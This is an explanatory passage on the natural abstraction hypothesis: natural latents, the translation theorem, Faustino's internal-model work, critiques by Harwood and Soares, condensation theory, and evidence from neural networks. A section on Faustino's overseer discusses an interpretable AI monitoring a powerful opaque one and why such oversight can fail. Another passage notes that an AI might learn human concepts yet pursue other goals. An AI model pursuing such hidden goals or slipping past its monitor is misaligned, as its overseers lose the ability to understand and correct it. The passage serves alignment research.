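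Most real systems are somewhere between the regular counter and the irregular one. Suppose the counter advances by 1 in 99% of steps and by 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability, in the rest. Over a single step, the full number is natural to within about 0.1 bits, while parity leaves 1.9 bits of dependence unexplained. But the effects of the irregular steps accumulate. If X2 is the number a thousand steps later, the present number predicts almost nothing about it except its parity, so parity is the natural latent.

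This is a small version of what happens in the gas, where collisions destroy the detail and leave the temperature. It also means that the natural latent depends on the choice of observables, even for one counter with one rule. Robert Adragna, who worked on the natural abstraction hypothesis in a later Dovetail fellowship, has been asking how natural abstractions can be universal and yet depend on the observer and the observer's goals. For the counter, at least, the two are compatible, because the latent varies with the time span an observer cares about but is the same for all observers who care about that time span.

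The slips also matter for Faustino's proposal to extend the principle to approximate regulators and approximate models. A controller that starts with an exact copy of the slightly unreliable counter, advances the copy by 1 at every step, and receives no further information will match the counter 99% of the time after one step, about 45% after a hundred, and 25% after a thousand, which is no better than guessing among the four numbers with the right parity. Its parity will always be right. An approximate version of the theorem would therefore have to specify how long the model must stay accurate. Over a long enough period, a controller that runs without correction can be relied on only for the abstraction.

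## What the work means for understanding and aligning an AI's concepts

People cared about things like friends, attractive trees and British pantomime (the examples in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*) long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Human values are therefore about latents in human models of the world rather than the positions of particles. To act on those values, an AI needs a counterpart of "friend" in its own model. Its goals also have to refer to that counterpart, because an AI could learn exactly what people mean by "friend" to predict their conversations and still pursue something else.

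The program hopes to use natural latents to find these counterparts. Its argument has six steps, only one of which is a theorem.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Human values refer to latents in human models of the world. | Premise |
| An AI that pursues those values needs counterparts of those latents. | Follows from the premise |
| If a human latent is natural over some observables, any latent in the AI's model that mediates between them approximately determines it. | Theorem, if the human and the AI assign the same probabilities to the observables |
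| Everyday concepts are natural latents, or structures built from them. | Hope |
| Researchers can find the mediating latents inside a neural network. | Hope |
| Engineers can make the AI's goals refer to what the researchers find. | Hope |

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the gap between the theorem and everyday concepts. They call the natural latent conditions "a fairly low-level tool" and expect concepts like "car" or "rolling" to involve several latents, each natural under different conditions. In 2024 they were still trying to work this out for a simple model of how things fall into clusters.

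If the hopes hold, researchers who study the insides of neural networks would know what to look for. They often try to reduce a network to a simpler circuit that does the same thing. Wentworth and Lorell think it is harder and more valuable to match parts of the network to things in the world that people also have concepts for. In their die example, a researcher could look for activity in Bob's network that makes the first hundred numbers independent of the next hundred. That activity must approximately encode the die's bias, however messy it looks, and the researcher can test for independence without first knowing how the network represents the bias.

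### Faustino's overseer

Faustino's work fits into the argument before the theorem in the table, which takes for granted that the AI has a model at all.

In his first post, Faustino imagines a very powerful AI that nobody understands and a friendly AI that oversees it. The powerful AI might be recharging, active, learning or inferring. People can interpret the friendly AI, so its model of the powerful one might give them clues about what the powerful one will do. Faustino warns readers not to rely too heavily on the analogy, because real systems may not satisfy the theorem's strong assumptions.

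Suppose they do, and the powerful AI goes through those four states in a fixed cycle. The friendly AI then has four states that change in step with them. But someone who looks inside the friendly AI may see only four unlabeled states. Even if this person knows the order of the powerful AI's activities, there are four ways to line up the two cycles. In this example, seeing both systems at the same moment would show which way is correct. For a large neural network, nobody could list the states, let alone match them. The theorem guarantees that a matching exists, but it doesn't show how to find the model inside a network or guarantee that people could understand it.

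The four states are already human concepts, because Faustino counts two configurations of the powerful AI as different states only if they differ substantially, and a person has to decide what counts as substantial. If the four states didn't follow a fixed rule but a more detailed description did, the friendly AI would have to copy the extra details, which might mean nothing to a human.

Another drawback of an overseer that runs without input is that if someone retrains the powerful AI, the friendly AI's model will carry on with the old cycle. Oversight matters most when a system does something unexpected. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Harwood notes that controllers in results like the Good Regulator Theorem respond to a random environment without modeling how it changes, while controllers in the Internal Model Principle model how the environment changes but don't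 respond to randomness. Harwood would like to combine the two approaches, and an overseer would need both abilities.

Even a combined theorem might not show that an AI uses its world model. One way to prove that an agent has a world model is to vary its environment, see how its behavior changes, and reconstruct the environment from the results. A successful reconstruction shows that the information is somewhere in the agent, but not that the agent uses it when choosing what to do. This matters for the last step in the table, because connecting an AI's goals to a structure that plays no part in its decisions would not change what it does.

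### Whether shared concepts come from the world

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Harwood rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and argues that when minds converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. They need similar senses, environments, goals, and constraints on memory and computation. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue.

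The argument about goals uses a game in which a player moves a cursor on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels and can flip the pixel under it. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. If it has to use a short program, it will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Another system scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the central four-by-four square, so it will probably develop "edge" and "center". The two systems see the same board and have the same memory limits, but they end up with different concepts. Harwood concludes that if the hypothesis requires similarity in all these respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds form identical concepts.

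The main reply, apparently from Wentworth, is that only the environments must be mostly the same. Different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. Goals can also differ, as long as they reward fairly general abilities and the system acquires those abilities. A weak or specialized agent may use only some of the natural abstractions. A highly capable one could avoid them all, but only very inefficiently, for example by simulating the world in full quantum detail. On this view, it would count against the hypothesis if capable systems with different goals failed to converge.

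The definition of a natural latent supports part of this reply. If the pixels start out random and independent, the only natural latent between any two of them is a constant. "Top half" comes from the scoring rule, not the board, so the theory never predicted that both players would learn it. But suppose an observer studies finished boards without knowing who played, and each system plays half the time and always gets a perfect score. The first system leaves the top left corner black and the lower part of the central square white, while the second does the opposite. If the observer takes one pixel from each place, either pixel reveals who played, and the player determines both. The player's identity, and hence its goal, is therefore an exact natural latent between them. Another commenter made a similar point less formally, arguing that if the two systems shared a board, each would have to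 learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

The reply's claim about the computation required has less support, since the translation theorem doesn't cover computation. Harwood suggests proving that an agent can achieve its goals only if they are expressed in terms of natural abstractions. That would be a selection theorem about which concepts an agent has.

### Whether the mathematics supports the hope

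Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shares the program's hope but criticized its mathematics in a March 2023 review. One of Wentworth's theorems concerns a process that repeatedly redraws each variable in a large collection at random, given the values of the others. Whatever this process leaves unchanged is the candidate abstraction. Once that abstraction is known, variables far along any sequence drawn from the collection provide almost no further information about the rest. Soares found that the theorem needs infinitely many variables and that its conclusion may not hold even approximately for a large finite number. This is a problem because Wentworth wanted the theorem to explain concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows.

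Soares also objected to Wentworth's use of a theorem about summaries. In the gas example, a thermometer reading summarizes what many molecules reveal about the temperature. The theorem describes the form probabilities take when such a short summary exists, but Soares wanted to know why short summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. In reply to a longer critique from the same month, Wentworth also admitted to having been overexcited and having assumed, from intuitions about physics, that distant things would share little information.

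The main mathematical post on natural latents came nine months after the review, according to the dates on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page. The theory answers the objection about infinity, because Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires only two observables and explicitly bounds the error. The objection about summaries still stands, because the theory doesn't explain why so much of the world should satisfy redundancy.

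Soares thought the field needed more people to reduce abstract claims to minimal examples, where mistakes become obvious. Faustino's posts do this for the Internal Model Principle. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) gives a related reason for encouraging fellows to write explanations: writing reveals the limits of the writer's understanding. Altair also tried to hire someone to write a computer-checkable proof of the principle, but the price seemed too high. Such a proof would have exposed the mistaken inclusion in Faustino's second post.

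### Which concepts an AI will learn

Soares expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it attends to. Adragna raises the same problem using the example of a collection of dogs. All the dogs may share one natural latent, but each smaller group may share something more. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group could have its own latent.

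One answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. For example, what all dogs have in common is useful in more places than what three particular dogs share. But size is a poor guide to what people care about, since an obscure microbe may be far more numerous than dogs. The translation theorem doesn't settle the question either. It guarantees that the human concept is present if the AI has a latent that mediates between the relevant dogs, but the AI may have no reason to model those dogs at all.

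Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many overlapping concepts at once. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate natural latents with two pictures. Alice draws green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of the green ones, and he adds his own purple lines. The green lines are the natural latent between the pictures. Suppose Alice also draws orange lines and sends them to Bob but not to Dana, who receives only the green lines and adds her own purple ones. No latent is then natural over all three pictures, because a latent needs the orange lines to explain everything Alice's and Bob's pictures share, but nobody can recover those lines from Dana's.

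Condensation uses a separate latent for each group of observables that share something. Here the green lines belong to all three pictures, the orange lines to Alice's and Bob's, and each set of purple lines to a single picture. To score a model on any group of pictures, one adds up the information in every latent that contributes to them and compares the total with the information in the pictures. Suppose each set of lines carries 10 bits. Dana's picture then contains 20 bits, and its green and purple latents also total 20. A model that combined the green and orange lines into one latent would need 30 bits to account for Dana's picture, so it would score worse.

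If two models of the same observables both score perfectly, they agree on each latent together with the latents that belong to larger groups. Alice and an AI would therefore agree on the green lines, and on the green and orange lines together. They might not agree on the orange lines alone, because the AI could store them in a code that only someone who knows the green lines can read. A 2026 comparison of the theories shows that the agreement between two exact natural latents is a special case of this result. It also shows how to get a weaker kind of natural latent from a condensation by combining everything that contributes to more than one observable. Here, that gives the green and orange lines together, which anyone can recover from any two of the three pictures.

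Condensation describes a world of overlapping concepts better than a single natural latent does. But a perfect score requires that every shared latent can be recovered from any one of the observables it contributes to, which is rarely possible with real data. For example, a single point in a cluster gives only a rough idea of where the center is. Like natural latents, condensation offers no method for finding the latents in a trained network.

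### Evidence from neural networks

A 2023 post that LessWrong lists under natural abstraction reported that a decoder could read another model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that model uses to represent its inputs) surprisingly accurately, even though the decoder had been trained with a different objective and a different dataset. This is a better test than comparing two nearly identical networks, because it varies two of the things that Harwood thinks must be similar. Another 2023 report also listed there found that large language models converge toward a human-like organization of concepts. That result is harder to interpret because language models learn from human writing.

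Similar representations also may not be natural latents. In the earlier coin-flip example, X1 consists of a shared flip B and a private flip N1. Two networks that both store all of X1 would match perfectly, although the natural latent is B alone. A more direct test would be to choose observables with a known natural latent, such as two distant chunks of a simulated gas, train networks with different designs and goals to predict them, and look for internal variables that mediate between the chunks. The translation theorem already implies that any such variables encode the temperature, so the experiment would show whether researchers can find them.

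*The Plan* proposes using ordinary physical systems to get feedback on the theory, on the grounds that if abstractions are natural, people can learn about them without studying AI. Adragna has been studying existing language models to see whether they learn the assumptions about the world that the hypothesis depends on.
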